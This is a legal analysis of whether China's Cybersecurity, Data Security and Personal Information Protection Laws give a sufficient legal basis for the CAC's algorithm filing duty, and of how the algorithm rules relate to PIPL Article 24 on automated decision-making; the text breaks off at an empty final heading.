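# The legal basis of China's algorithm filing in the Cybersecurity, Data Security and Personal Information Protection Laws

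## What is algorithm filing, and why does it need a basis in law?

Algorithm filing (*suanfa beian*) requires certain online services in China to submit prescribed information about their algorithms to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which records it and issues a number. The CAC coordinates the supervision of the internet, data and algorithms. The duty dates from 1 March 2022, when the Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the Algorithm Provisions) took effect. The CAC and three other agencies issued them, citing as their basis three statutes and an older regulation of the State Council, China's central government. The statutes are the Cybersecurity Law (CSL), in force since June 2017, the Data Security Law (DSL), in force since September 2021, and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021. The citation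 matters because a Chinese agency may not create a new duty for companies on its own authority.

### What a provider must do

The Algorithm Provisions apply to anyone who uses "algorithmic recommendation technology" to provide internet information services in mainland China. The term is wider than it sounds. Article 2, in the translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, lists five types of algorithm:

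- generative or synthetic, which produce content such as text, images or speech;
- personalised recommendation, which choose content to suit the individual user;
- ranking and selection, which decide what goes into a trending list or to the top of a page;
- search filter, which decide what a query brings up;
- dispatching and decision-making, which for example share out orders among a platform's delivery riders.

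The list ends with "and other such algorithmic technologies", so it is open-ended. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of China's AI rules by Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, gives news feeds, short video, search ranking and online shopping as typical cases.

Only some of these companies have to file. Article 24 limits the duty to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" (the public-opinion test), which roughly means services that can sway what the public thinks or move people to act together. Officials do not always keep to this limit. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a filing guide from Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau, paraphrases the rule as requiring every company that uses recommendation algorithms to serve users in China to file, which is much broader than the rule itself if read literally.

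A provider that meets the test has 10 working days from the day it launches the service to enter the following in the CAC's online filing system: its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report on the algorithm, and the content it proposes to make public. The Algorithm Provisions do not specify what the self-assessment report must contain. Article 24 also leaves the list of items open ("and other such information"), and the authorities have asked for more. According to the Guangzhou bureau, a company prepares four main documents: a letter of commitment, a statement of how it carries out its responsibility for algorithm security, the self-assessment report, and the content for publication. Article 24 does not mention the first two, though the second corresponds to Article 7, which requires providers to set up internal systems for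 reviewing algorithms, protecting data and handling security incidents.

Article 25 gives the CAC or its provincial office 30 working days to respond. If the materials are complete, it must record the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. If they are incomplete, it must refuse and tell the provider why within the same period. The article lists no other ground for refusal and gives the authority no express power to reject an algorithm because of its design, though Liu (2025) notes in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that the legal nature of filing is in dispute. Under these two articles, a service can therefore run for up to 40 working days, about eight weeks, before it has a number.

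Once a provider has its filing number, Article 26 requires it to display the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information. The provider must report any change in the filed information within 10 working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service. Under Article 31, a provider that does not file faces a warning, public criticism and an order to correct the violation. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. These penalties apply only where no law or administrative regulation already sets its own. Under Article 33, the authorities cancel a filing obtained with false materials.

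Two later rules extended the filing duty. Article 19 of the 2022 provisions on deep synthesis (AI-generated or AI-altered text, sound, images and video) applies the filing procedure of the Algorithm Provisions to deep synthesis providers that meet the public-opinion test, and to the companies that supply them with technology. This cross-reference appears in the translation on CYRILLA but is missing from AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). Article 17 of the 2023 measures on generative AI, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), extends the duty to generative AI services that meet the same test.

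On 9 November 2026 the CAC closed the original algorithm filing website and opened a single system for algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and blockchain, which it announced in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). Article 24 still names the old system. The CAC also runs a separate filing for generative AI services themselves, which shares the new website but has its own public list, and its totals do not count algorithm filings. By 31 October 2026 that list had reached 1,245 services, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on models already filed, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

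### Where the Algorithm Provisions rank

In Chinese law, "laws" and "regulations" are instruments of different rank, and an instrument's rank determines what it can do. English writing on China tends to call all of these instruments "laws" or "regulations" regardless of rank.

| Rank | Who issues it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Law (*falü*) | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | CSL, DSL, PIPL |
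| Administrative regulation (*xingzheng fagui*) | The State Council | Internet Information Services Measures |
| Departmental rule (*bumen guizhang*) | Ministries and similar agencies | Algorithm Provisions, deep synthesis provisions, generative AI measures |

The title of a Chinese legal text does not reliably show its rank, which depends on who issued it and how. The Internet Information Services Measures and the generative AI measures are both called "measures" (*banfa*), but the first is an administrative regulation and the second a departmental rule. The premier signs administrative regulations. A CAC meeting approved the Algorithm Provisions on 16 November 2021, and they were issued on 31 December as Order No. 9, signed by the heads of the CAC, the national market regulator, the police ministry and the ministry for industry and information technology. This is the procedure for a joint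 departmental rule, which agencies may use when a subject falls within the remit of more than one of them.

These ranks are set by the Legislation Law, which governs how China makes statutes and other norms. Under Article 99, laws prevail over administrative regulations, and both prevail over rules. Article 102 gives departmental rules equal authority with one another. The deep synthesis provisions and the generative AI measures both refer to the filing duty and apply it to more companies, but they are also departmental rules, so they cannot supply the higher authority that a departmental rule needs.

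The need for that authority comes from Article 91, the provision on which everything else here turns. Its second paragraph confines departmental rules to implementing laws or the State Council's regulations, decisions and orders. It then adds a prohibition. Where such a higher norm provides no grounds, in the wording of China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a departmental rule may not reduce or impair people's rights or "increase their obligations", and the prohibition covers companies as well as citizens. Nor may the rule add to the powers of the department that issues it. (This is the current numbering, after the amendment of March 2023. When the CAC issued the Algorithm Provisions the same limit stood in Article 80, and older commentary cites it under that number.)

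Filing falls under both parts of the prohibition. A provider must write a report on its algorithm, submit it, keep it up to date and display a filing number, or risk a fine, and these requirements are obligations on any ordinary reading. The CAC also gains the power to demand the documents and punish those who withhold them. The filing duty is therefore valid only if a law, or a State Council regulation, decision or order, provides a basis for it.

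Article 91 leaves open how specific the basis must be. The Chinese text, as reproduced by the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, has only the word *yiju* ("basis" or "grounds"). On a strict reading, the higher norm would have to mention filing, or at least a duty to report to the regulator. On a loose reading, it would only have to set a general duty that filing helps to carry out, such as keeping a network secure. The paragraph's opening sentence gives the loose reading some support, since implementing a law usually means adding detail that the law lacks. Taken too far, though, the loose reading would leave the prohibition with almost no effect, because an agency can nearly always find a general duty in a higher norm.

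A rule that exceeds an agency's authority does not lapse automatically under these provisions. Article 107 makes exceeding the limits of authority a ground for modifying or annulling a norm, and Article 108 lets the State Council modify or annul an inappropriate departmental rule. Under Article 110, companies and citizens may ask the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to review an administrative regulation, but not a departmental rule. The agencies must report each new rule to the State Council within 30 days of promulgation. This reporting is also called *beian*, and the requirement applied to the rule that created algorithm filing.

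### What Article 1 cites

Chinese rules usually open with a statement of their purpose and legal basis. Article 1 of the Algorithm Provisions lists the aims, including national security, the public interest and the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. It then states that the agencies made the Provisions on the basis of the CSL, the DSL, the PIPL, the Internet Information Services Measures "and other such laws and administrative regulations".

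Article 1 does not cite specific articles of the four instruments it names. A lawyer who wants to know which provision supports the filing duty in Article 24, as opposed to the ban on fake accounts in Article 14 or the protection of older users in Article 19, has to search all four. Even that search may not settle the question, because the list is open-ended and someone defending the duty can always point to another law that the agencies did not name. This is not a legal defect in itself, since Article 91 of the Legislation Law requires a basis to exist but does not require the rule to identify it. However, the citation in Article 1 proves very little beyond where the agencies believed their authority lay.

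The fourth instrument, the Internet Information Services Measures, which the State Council is now revising, ranks below the three laws. Under Article 91, however, an administrative regulation can serve as a basis just as a law can. The filing duty could therefore have a legal basis even if the three laws do not provide one.

Nothing in the drafting history suggests that the agencies reconsidered the legal basis. The CAC published a draft on 27 August 2021, with comments due by 26 September, and Articles 20 to 22 already contained the filing duty. Article 1 of the draft, which DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) prints in Chinese and English, cites the same four instruments as the final text, in the same order and with the same open ending. The final text changed only the aims in that article, moving "socialist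 core values" from last place to second and replacing the "healthy" development of internet services with "healthy and orderly" development.

The revision made larger changes elsewhere. The CAC was the sole regulator in the draft and one of four in the final version. The deadline for reporting changes went from 5 working days to 10. The draft required a provider to cancel its filing at least 30 working days before closing a service (the English translation omits "before"), while the final version allows 20 working days after closure. The maximum fine rose from 30,000 yuan to 100,000. The agencies clearly reviewed the filing articles with some care, but they still added no reference to a specific provision of higher-ranking legislation.

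The rule closely followed the two newer laws. When the CAC released the draft, the legislature had passed both the DSL and the PIPL earlier that year, but neither was in force. The DSL took effect five days later, on 1 September, and the PIPL on 1 November. The CAC approved the final text on 16 November, and the Algorithm Provisions took effect on 1 March the following year. The CAC was probably preparing the rule as part of the same programme as the statutes, which is a reason to look in them for the source of the filing duty. However, the shared timetable is weak evidence that the legislature had approved this particular duty.

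Later rules give a further reason not to rely on the citation. The deep synthesis provisions cite the same four instruments. The generative AI measures cite the three laws and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, but not the Internet Information Services Measures. The April 2026 rules on AI services that imitate human personalities also cite the three laws, along with the State Council's regulation on protecting minors online, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The other instruments cited vary with the subject, but the three laws appear each time, whatever the rule requires. They now look like a standard preamble, and whether any of them supports a duty to file depends on what its articles provide.

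## What do the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law contribute?

Between them, the CSL and the DSL contain counterparts to many of the rules that accompany algorithm filing, including those on the CAC's coordinating role, the removal of unlawful content, complaint channels, inspections, data security systems and ethics. Neither law has a counterpart to the filing duty itself. When the CAC issued the Algorithm Provisions, neither law contained the word "algorithm". The CSL gained it on 1 January 2026, in a new article on AI.

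### Duties with a counterpart in the two laws

The October 2025 amendment added new Articles 3 and 20 to the CSL. Old Articles 3 to 18 are therefore numbered one higher, and those from old Article 19 to the start of the penalties chapter are numbered two higher. The amending decision, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, did not reword any of the CSL articles in the table.

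For the Cybersecurity Law, the table draws on CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a Georgetown University research centre's translation of the amended law. For the DSL, it draws on the National People's Congress' official English text, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). "Textual" means that the wording is closely similar, and "inference" means that the link rests only on similar subject matter.

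| Duty in the Algorithm Provisions | Closest counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|
| CAC coordinates supervision (Art. 3) | CSL 9 (old 8); DSL 6 | Textual |
| Stop, delete and report unlawful content (Art. 9) | CSL 49 (old 47) | Textual |
| Complaint channels (Art. 22) | CSL 51 (old 49) | Textual |
| Cooperation with inspections (Art. 28) | CSL 51 (old 49) | Textual |
| Technical help for inspectors (Art. 28) | CSL 30 (old 28) | Inference |
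| Respect for ethics (Art. 4) | DSL 8 | Textual |
| No algorithms that breach ethics (Art. 8) | DSL 8 and 28 | Inference |
| Security management systems (Art. 7) | DSL 27 | Textual for data security, otherwise inference |
| Grading of providers (Art. 23) | DSL 21 | Inference |
| Filing (Art. 24) | None | None |

In Chinese, Article 3 of the Algorithm Provisions describes the CAC's role in almost the same words as the 2016 CSL. The CSL makes the CAC responsible for coordinating (*tongchou xietiao*) cybersecurity work and related supervision, and Article 3 replaces "cybersecurity work" with the governance of algorithmic recommendation services. This assumes that governing algorithms is part of cybersecurity, which is open to question. The CSL defines cybersecurity as protecting networks against attacks, intrusions, illegal use and accidents, and keeping data intact, secret and available. A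 trending list that works as designed would not normally threaten networks or data in these ways.

The CSL's chapter on network information security goes further because it deals with content. Under Article 49, a network operator that finds unlawful information must stop transmitting it, delete it or take similar measures, prevent its spread, keep records and report to the authorities. Article 9 of the Algorithm Provisions lists the same five steps in the same order. Article 9 is somewhat wider, because the CSL article covers only information that users publish, while Article 9 can also cover text or images that the algorithm produced.

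CSL Article 51 requires operators to set up and publicise channels for complaints, and Article 22 of the Provisions adds a clear procedure and a time limit for replies. Article 51 also requires operators to cooperate with lawful inspections, and Article 28 of the Provisions repeats this. But Article 28 also requires "technical, data, etc., support and assistance", in the translation by Toner and colleagues, and the CSL is a weaker source for this duty. Article 30 of the CSL expressly requires operators to give technical help only to the police and state security agencies, for protecting national security and investigating crimes. The Provisions extend such help to the CAC and the telecoms and market regulators. "Cooperate" in Article 51 could be read broadly enough to cover this, but the text does not require that reading.

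The DSL's clearest contribution is on ethics. Its Article 8 requires anyone who processes data to obey laws and regulations, respect social morality and ethics, observe business and professional ethics, and be honest and trustworthy. Article 4 of the Provisions repeats this list nearly item by item and adds fairness, openness and scientific soundness. Article 10 of the CSL (formerly Article 9) has a shorter list that omits professional ethics. The DSL less directly supports Article 8 of the Provisions, which bans algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Article 28 of the DSL, as translated in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), requires work on "new data technologies" to conform to social morals and ethics, but it is open to interpretation whether that phrase includes a recommendation model.

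Article 7 of the Provisions requires a provider to have internal systems for a long list of tasks, including data security and the handling of security incidents. The data security requirement comes directly from DSL Article 27, which calls for a management system covering the whole process of handling data. The requirement on security incidents has a counterpart in CSL Article 27 (old 25). Neither law specifically requires a company to review how its algorithm works or to carry out an ethics review of its technology.

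The DSL and the Provisions both use grading, but they grade different things. DSL Article 21 grades data by its importance and by the harm that would follow if someone leaked, altered or misused it. Article 23 of the Provisions grades providers by their influence on public opinion, the type of content, the number of users, how far the algorithm interferes with what users do, and the importance of the data. Only the last criterion overlaps with the DSL.

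Both laws require some companies to send reports to a regulator. Under DSL Article 30, companies that handle "important data", which official catalogues identify, must submit periodic risk assessments. Under CSL Article 40 (formerly 38), operators of critical information infrastructure, such as energy or transport networks, must test their security at least once a year and submit the results. These duties are the closest either law comes to filing, but they depend on the kind of data or network, so a short-video app could be exempt from both and still have to file its algorithm.

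### The public-opinion test

Whether the app has to file depends on the public-opinion test, which the Algorithm Provisions do not define. Lawyers take its meaning from the CAC's 2018 rules on security assessment, translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018). Those rules list forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, communication groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming, information sharing and mini-apps. They also include any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people for specific activities.

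The 2018 definition formally applies only to the 2018 rules, so using it for algorithm filing is an inference. It is a good inference because Article 27 of the Algorithm Provisions requires providers that meet the same test to carry out a security assessment under "relevant State regulations", which are most likely the 2018 rules.

The CAC had already used this idea in October 2017, when it published rules that graded new technology in online news services by its "news and public opinion nature and social mobilization capacity" (DigiChina, *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications*, 2017). The 2018 rules extended this beyond news.

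Under the 2018 rules, a provider must assess itself when it launches such a service, when new technology or a growing user base greatly changes the service's influence, when unlawful or harmful content spreads despite its safeguards, or when the authorities demand it in writing. The provider must submit its report before launching the service or introducing the new technology. Algorithm filing is due within 10 working days after launch, so a provider that must do both for a new service has to complete the assessment first.

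The assessment focuses on eight subjects, including staffing, identity checks, logs of what users post, complaint handling and help for the police. Personal data appears in only one of the eight, alongside unlawful content and "the risk of losing control over social mobilization". The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, concluded that the rules aim at political security for the government and the Communist Party rather than protecting users' data, and the list of subjects largely supports this conclusion.

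The 2018 rules cite the CSL, the Internet Information Services Measures and older rules on the security of international network connections. The legislature did not pass the DSL or the PIPL until 2021, so the test that now triggers algorithm filing was in use before China had a general law on personal information.

Practitioners read it broadly. Wang and Yang, lawyers at Guantao, write in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?* that any company offering information services to the public may fall within it. This is cautious advice to clients and probably describes more companies than file. According to their figures, the CAC had published only 448 filed algorithms outside deep synthesis by August 2024, most of them for personalised recommendation.

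Whether read broadly or narrowly, the test depends on a service's influence on the public, not its use of personal data. A forum therefore meets it even if it keeps no profiles of its users, but a payroll program that stores many identity numbers does not.

### A search engine that uses no personal data

Suppose a search engine ranks web pages only by how well they match the query, how many other pages link to them and how recent they are. Two people who type the same words at the same moment see the same list.

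The Algorithm Provisions apply to this engine because Article 2 lists search filter algorithms. Wang and Yang describe a search algorithm as one that matches content to an input or a search need, which requires no knowledge of the person searching. The Internet Information Services Measures define an internet information service as any activity that provides information to users over the internet, and the definition does not mention personal data.

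Whether the search engine has to file is less certain. The 2018 rules do not name search engines, so it would have to come under their catch-all, and it gives the public no obvious place to speak. But it affects what people read about a strike or a food scandal. The agencies were aware of this, since Article 14 of the Algorithm Provisions forbids manipulating search rankings or hot search terms to influence public opinion. On the broad reading, a general search engine has to file. A search box in a museum's online catalogue probably does not, although Wang and Yang's advice, taken very literally, would require it to file too.

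The PIPL does not apply to the ranking, because the engine analyses nothing about the user and makes no decision about any individual (the subject of PIPL Article 24). A real engine would also keep logs and index pages that name people, and the PIPL would govern how it handled that information. But the filing duty does not depend on handling such information, so its legal basis for this engine must be the CSL, the DSL, the Internet Information Services Measures or some other instrument not named in Article 1 of the Provisions.

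The Data Security Law applies because it defines data as any record of information, but its duties mainly concern keeping data safe and using it lawfully. The order of search results has little to do with either.

The CSL is a better candidate for the legal basis of filing. In *迈入"智能时代"新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变* (2026), Fang Yu, a consultant to a Beijing law firm, calls it the main higher-ranking basis for China's online content rules. Fang describes a process in which users may not publish unlawful content, platforms watch for it and regulators enforce the rules. Filing fits this process only loosely, because a provider must file whether or not any unlawful content has appeared. The CSL clearly authorises supervision of what the engine shows, but it is much less clear that this includes a standing duty to report how it ranks content.

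### Can Article 20 of the CSL support a duty to file?

Article 20 of the amended CSL might fill this gap, since it mentions both algorithms and supervision. Under its first paragraph, the state supports basic AI research and "key technologies such as algorithms", and builds up training data and computing power. The state also refines ethical rules for AI, strengthens risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision, and encourages AI's sound development and use. Under the second paragraph, it supports using AI to protect networks.

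The first draft of the amendment, in September 2025, contained nothing on AI, according to Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025). The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee proposed the AI clause in October, after legislators, local authorities and members of the public had asked for one. China had no general AI law to put it in. The State Council had listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025.

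Some lawyers expect the clause to partly fill the role of such a law. Caixin reports that Zhang Yanlai, the director of a Zhejiang law firm, thinks it gives future AI safety rules a legal foundation. The practical argument for applying this to filing is that a regulator cannot monitor or supervise algorithms it does not know about, and a register is a fairly mild way to find out about them. The legislature also knew, or should have known, that the CAC had run a register since 2022. CAC officials attended the committee's article-by-article review, and the final text calls for stronger supervision. A reader who thinks a general task is enough under the Legislation Law's limit on departmental rules could therefore accept the clause as a sufficient basis for filing.

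The wording of Article 20 weighs against treating it as a legal basis for algorithm filing. The state is the subject of every verb, and the article neither imposes a duty on companies nor delegates rulemaking to any department. The CSL also sets no penalty for breaching it. Other CSL articles do contain such duties and delegations. Article 23 (old 21) begins with the state implementing a system of graded network protection, then lists what "network operators shall" do. Article 39 (old 37) requires a security assessment before certain data leaves China and expressly leaves the details to measures that the CAC and other departments draw up.

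Two commentators who disagree about the value of the clause both describe it as a statement of policy that still lacks operative rules. Zhang Linghan (2026), a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, welcomes the clause but argues in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障* that implementing it should include specifying the safety duties of those who develop and deploy AI. Hung Chin-fu (2026), a Taiwanese political scientist, objects in *評析近期中國將人工智慧納入《網路安全法》對民主、法治與人權的衝擊* that the amendment gives individuals no concrete rights or remedies.

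Article 20's scope is also a problem. It mentions algorithms only as a technology whose development the state supports, and the supervision it provides for is of AI. The Algorithm Provisions cover ranking and search methods whether or not they use AI, so a search engine that counts links and matching words might have to file yet fall outside Article 20.

The case against treating Article 20 as a legal basis for the filing duty is stronger. The article confirms that supervising AI is a task of the state, which helps the CAC defend its general role, but it does not expressly impose a filing duty on companies. It also took effect three years and ten months after the filing duty, so the agencies cannot have relied on it when they made the Algorithm Provisions, and its text does not confirm rules already in force.

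## What does Article 24 require, and do the algorithm rules carry it out?

The PIPL does not contain the word "algorithm" either, but its Article 24 regulates many of the decisions that algorithms make about people, under the name "automated decision-making". The Algorithm Provisions repeat much of it and add some duties on notice and user tags. They leave out the right to refuse a decision that a machine makes alone. (The filing duty is also in an Article 24, that of the Provisions, but the shared number is a coincidence.)

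### What PIPL Article 24 covers

Article 73 of the PIPL defines automated decision-making as using computer programs to "automatically analyze or assess" a person's behaviour, habits, interests, or financial, health, credit or other status, and making decisions on that basis (*Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021). Choosing a video for someone counts as a decision, because Article 24 treats pushing information to people as one use of automated decision-making.

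Article 73 of the PIPL defines "automated decision-making", although Wang Xixin (2026) writes in *China*, a survey of automated decisions by public bodies, that the law leaves the term undefined. Wang's main point, that no national legislation defines automated *administrative* decisions, still holds. Wang also infers from Article 33, which extends the PIPL to state organs, that government agencies must meet the same standards of transparency and fairness as companies.

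The first of Article 24's three paragraphs applies to any personal information handler, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. The handler must guarantee that its automated decisions are transparent and their results fair, and it may not set unreasonably different prices or other trading terms for different people. This allows some differences, perhaps a discount for new customers, but the law does not define "unreasonable". Wen and Zhu (2025), in *从消费者权到个人信息保护*, call this paragraph the central clause against *dashuju shashu*, the practice of using data to charge loyal customers more. They add that platforms have found variants, such as excluding regular customers from promotions during the annual "Double Eleven" sales.

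Under the next paragraph, a company that uses automated decision-making to push information or marketing to people must also offer either an option that ignores their personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse. The company may choose which to offer.

The last paragraph of Article 24 applies only to decisions with a "major influence" on a person's rights and interests. That person may require the handler to explain the decision and may refuse to let the handler decide solely by automated means. The law sets no threshold for a "major" influence and does not specify what an explanation must contain.

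Wang Menglu's *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China* (2024) compares this right of refusal with Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Chinese right is worded more broadly because it lacks the GDPR's exceptions for decisions that a contract makes necessary, that a law authorises or to which the person explicitly consents. However, the PIPL lists none of the safeguards that the GDPR requires, which include at least human intervention and a chance to state one's view and contest the result. A loan applicant in China can refuse a purely automated decision. The word "solely" suggests that a bank employee must then take part if the bank decides at all, but the article does not state this, and it gives the applicant no procedure for contesting the outcome.

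Handlers also have to do some work in advance. Article 55 requires an impact assessment before any use of personal data for automated decision-making, however minor the decisions. Under Article 56, the assessment must cover:

- whether the purpose and method are lawful, legitimate and necessary;
- the effect on people's rights and the security risks;
- whether the safeguards are lawful, effective and in proportion to the risk.

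The handler must keep the report for at least three years. Neither article requires it to publish the report or send it to a regulator, although Article 63 lets regulators inspect and copy relevant records. In an algorithm filing, by contrast, the company sends its self-assessment report to the CAC, but only after the service has launched. A company subject to both duties can probably reuse much of the text, but neither rule allows it to substitute one report for the other.

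### What the Algorithm Provisions repeat, add and leave out

| PIPL Article 24 | Algorithm Provisions | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent decisions | Art. 16: tell users about the algorithm and publish how it works in outline | More specific, but about the algorithm rather than a particular decision |
| Fair results | Art. 4: respect fairness and justice | General principle with no penalty |
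| No unreasonable differences in price or terms | Art. 21 | Close repetition, for consumers only |
| Non-personalised option or easy refusal | Art. 17 | Adds control over user tags |
| Explanation of decisions with a major effect | Art. 17 | Duty of the provider, with no mention of a request |
| Right to refuse a solely automated decision | None | Missing |

Article 16 of the Provisions makes the PIPL's broad demand for transparency somewhat more specific. Providers must clearly notify users that they use algorithmic recommendation, and must publish its "basic principles, purposes and motives, main operational mechanisms", in the translation by Toner and colleagues. These duties apply even if the algorithm uses no personal data. But the published information explains only how the system works in general, so a user who reads it may still not know why the system treated her as it did.

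The agencies were less demanding about the clarity of the rules for search, ranking and display, which Article 12 only "encourages" providers to make more transparent and understandable. An (2023), in *算法透明层次论*, a study of algorithmic transparency, notes that the draft had taken a mandatory approach and takes the change as a sign that the rule-makers had doubts about compulsion.

Article 17, like the PIPL, lets providers choose between offering an option that does not target individual characteristics and offering a convenient off switch, though the two rules are not quite identical. Article 17 also requires providers to stop the recommendation service immediately once a user switches it off, and to let users select or delete the tags used to target them, such as "football fan" or "new parent". The PIPL has no specific rule on tags.

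A user who turns off recommendations may be left with little to use, since Article 17 of the algorithm rules does not require the provider to offer another feed. Article 16 of the PIPL helps a little by barring companies from denying someone a product for refusing consent to the use of their data, unless the product needs the data to work.

The pricing rule in Article 21 adds little. It bans unreasonable differences in price or terms based on consumers' preferences, trading habits and similar characteristics, but it has no penalty of its own. Article 32 requires the authorities to deal with breaches under other laws and rules, so enforcement depends on legislation such as the PIPL.

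Article 17 also requires providers to give an explanation and bear liability "according to the law" when their use of algorithms has a major influence on users' rights and interests. Unlike the PIPL's right to an explanation, which the individual must invoke, this duty does not depend on a request. That could help users who do not know that an algorithm has affected them. But the Provisions are as vague as the PIPL about what counts as a major influence and what the explanation should contain, details that an implementing rule could have supplied.

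The most important omission from the Provisions is the right to refuse a solely automated decision. Anyone whose personal data goes into such a decision still has this right under the PIPL, which the Provisions cannot override because they rank below it. But the Provisions do not require providers to build a way to exercise the right, and their penalties do not cover a provider that ignores it.

Being able to switch an algorithm off is no substitute for having a person review its decision. Suppose a delivery platform's algorithm sharply cuts the number of orders it sends to one rider. Switching the algorithm off, if she could, would probably leave her with no orders at all. Article 20 of the Provisions requires the platform to protect riders' pay and rest and to improve its dispatch algorithms, but only the PIPL comes close to giving her a human review.

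The agencies also removed a protection against discrimination. The draft's Article 10 barred "discriminatory or biased user tags" and the final text does not, as Webster notes in a summary of the changes that accompanies the translation by Toner and colleagues. Article 10 now bans only tags based on unlawful or harmful information. The agencies may have thought the clause unnecessary once the PIPL's fairness duty was in force, but Webster gives no reason for the change.

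The omission matters most where no price is involved. Article 21 applies if a shopping site tags someone as wealthy and charges them more, but it does not obviously help a woman if a job site tags her as a likely mother and hides well-paid posts from her. To challenge this, she would have to rely on the PIPL's general requirement of fair results or on some other law. The 2023 measures on generative AI require steps against discrimination by race, gender, age and occupation, as Wang Menglu notes, but they do not cover an ordinary recommendation feed.

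### A short-video app and a bank

A short-video app that learns from what each user watches and skips is subject to both the PIPL and the Provisions. Because the app analyses people's habits and interests and decides what to show them, its operator must carry out a PIPL impact assessment before this starts. Under the Provisions, the operator must tell users about the algorithm and let them delete their tags. It must also file, because short video is on the CAC's 2018 list of services that meet the public-opinion test.

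The PIPL's rights to an explanation and to refuse will seldom matter to this app's viewers, because one badly chosen video hardly affects anyone's rights. They might matter to someone who earns a living from the app if the algorithm suddenly stops recommending their videos. It is an open question whether that loss of income counts as a "major influence".

A bank might score loan applicants by their income, debts and repayment history and reject those below a certain score. This is plainly automated decision-making, since Article 73 names financial and credit status. Refusing a loan probably also counts as a decision with a major influence. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision covered by the European right, although Chinese law has no equivalent text. The bank must therefore assess the impact beforehand, explain a refusal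 on request and respect an applicant's objection to a purely automated decision.

A bank normally does not have to file an internal credit-scoring algorithm. The score does not provide information to users through an internet service, so it falls outside the Algorithm Provisions. Even if an online lender's scoring came within the Provisions, it would not have to be filed, because it would not influence public opinion or mobilise anyone. The bank might have to file for another part of its app, such as a discussion forum with a personalised feed.

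The bank may not need the applicant's consent to collect the data. Mondaq's *China releases its first guiding cases on data rights protection* summarises Guiding Case 266, which concerned a service that let customers pay after use. The court held that collecting their credit information was necessary for the contract and did not infringe their rights. The company had collected the data in the least intrusive way and clearly notified its users. But the ruling was about collecting data. Article 24 makes no exception for contracts, so a lender that lawfully collects credit data still has to explain the decisions it makes with them.

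The two examples show how poorly the filing duty fits PIPL Article 24. A loan refusal usually matters far more to the person than a video recommendation, but only the video algorithm goes into the CAC's register.

### What a filing proves about transparency and fairness

A filing number shows that a provider's documents were complete, not that anyone tested the algorithm for fairness. Liu describes the authorities' review as formal rather than substantive.

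The documents may reveal little about the model. A user who registered on the CAC's filing system in December 2022 found that the form required information about the company and basic information about the algorithm. The form marked details of the model and the source of its training data as "optional", and a provider could file without them. The CAC has since replaced that website, so the fields may have changed, but the Provisions still do not require a provider to hand over its model or data.

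The public gets less information than the CAC. According to Liu, people can look up the type of algorithm, the company responsible, the filing number and an outline of how the algorithm works. Liu objects that the rules do not specify in detail what a provider must publish, so companies largely decide for themselves, and what they publish is thin and hard to use. The wording of the filing duty supports this criticism, because it requires providers to submit the content they *intend* to publish. Article 16 sets the topics but not the level of detail. A sentence saying that an app ranks videos by predicted interest would arguably cover its "basic principles" but give users almost no new information.

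Wang Menglu sees more value in the register because it gives regulators a basic understanding of the algorithms in use, and a record that may later help them decide how far a provider is responsible for harm. If a company states in its filing that prices do not depend on users' profiles, and investigators then find that they do, the filing becomes useful evidence. Until someone investigates, however, the filing is only the company's own account.

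Companies have a reasonable case for keeping some details secret. Wang Menglu warns that publishing source code or the variables in a credit model could let competitors copy the model, help borrowers manipulate their scores and make the system easier to attack. This argument became stronger on 1 June 2026, when the national market regulator's new trade secret rules took effect. The rules list data, algorithms, computer programs and code among the technical information that companies can protect, according to China Daily's *Data, algorithms added to trade secret regulations* (2026). However, algorithms do not automatically qualify as trade secrets, and the rules cannot override duties under the PIPL, which ranks above them.

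Secrecy is a much better reason for withholding details from the public than from the CAC, because Article 29 of the Provisions already forbids officials who inspect algorithms from disclosing or selling the commercial secrets they learn. An instead defends the optional fields by arguing that models vary too much for one compulsory list. For instance, some methods start from randomly chosen values that a company could not meaningfully explain on a form. This variation justifies a flexible form, but not letting a provider leave the whole model section blank without giving a reason.

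Secrecy also does not rule out an explanation to an individual. An distinguishes between explaining a model as a whole and explaining one result to the person it affects. A bank can explain a result by telling an applicant what would have changed it, such as a lower debt or a longer repayment history, without revealing its code or the weight of every variable. Applicants may still use such answers to manipulate their scores, but the bank has little reason to object if they respond by paying off a debt.

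### Explanations in court

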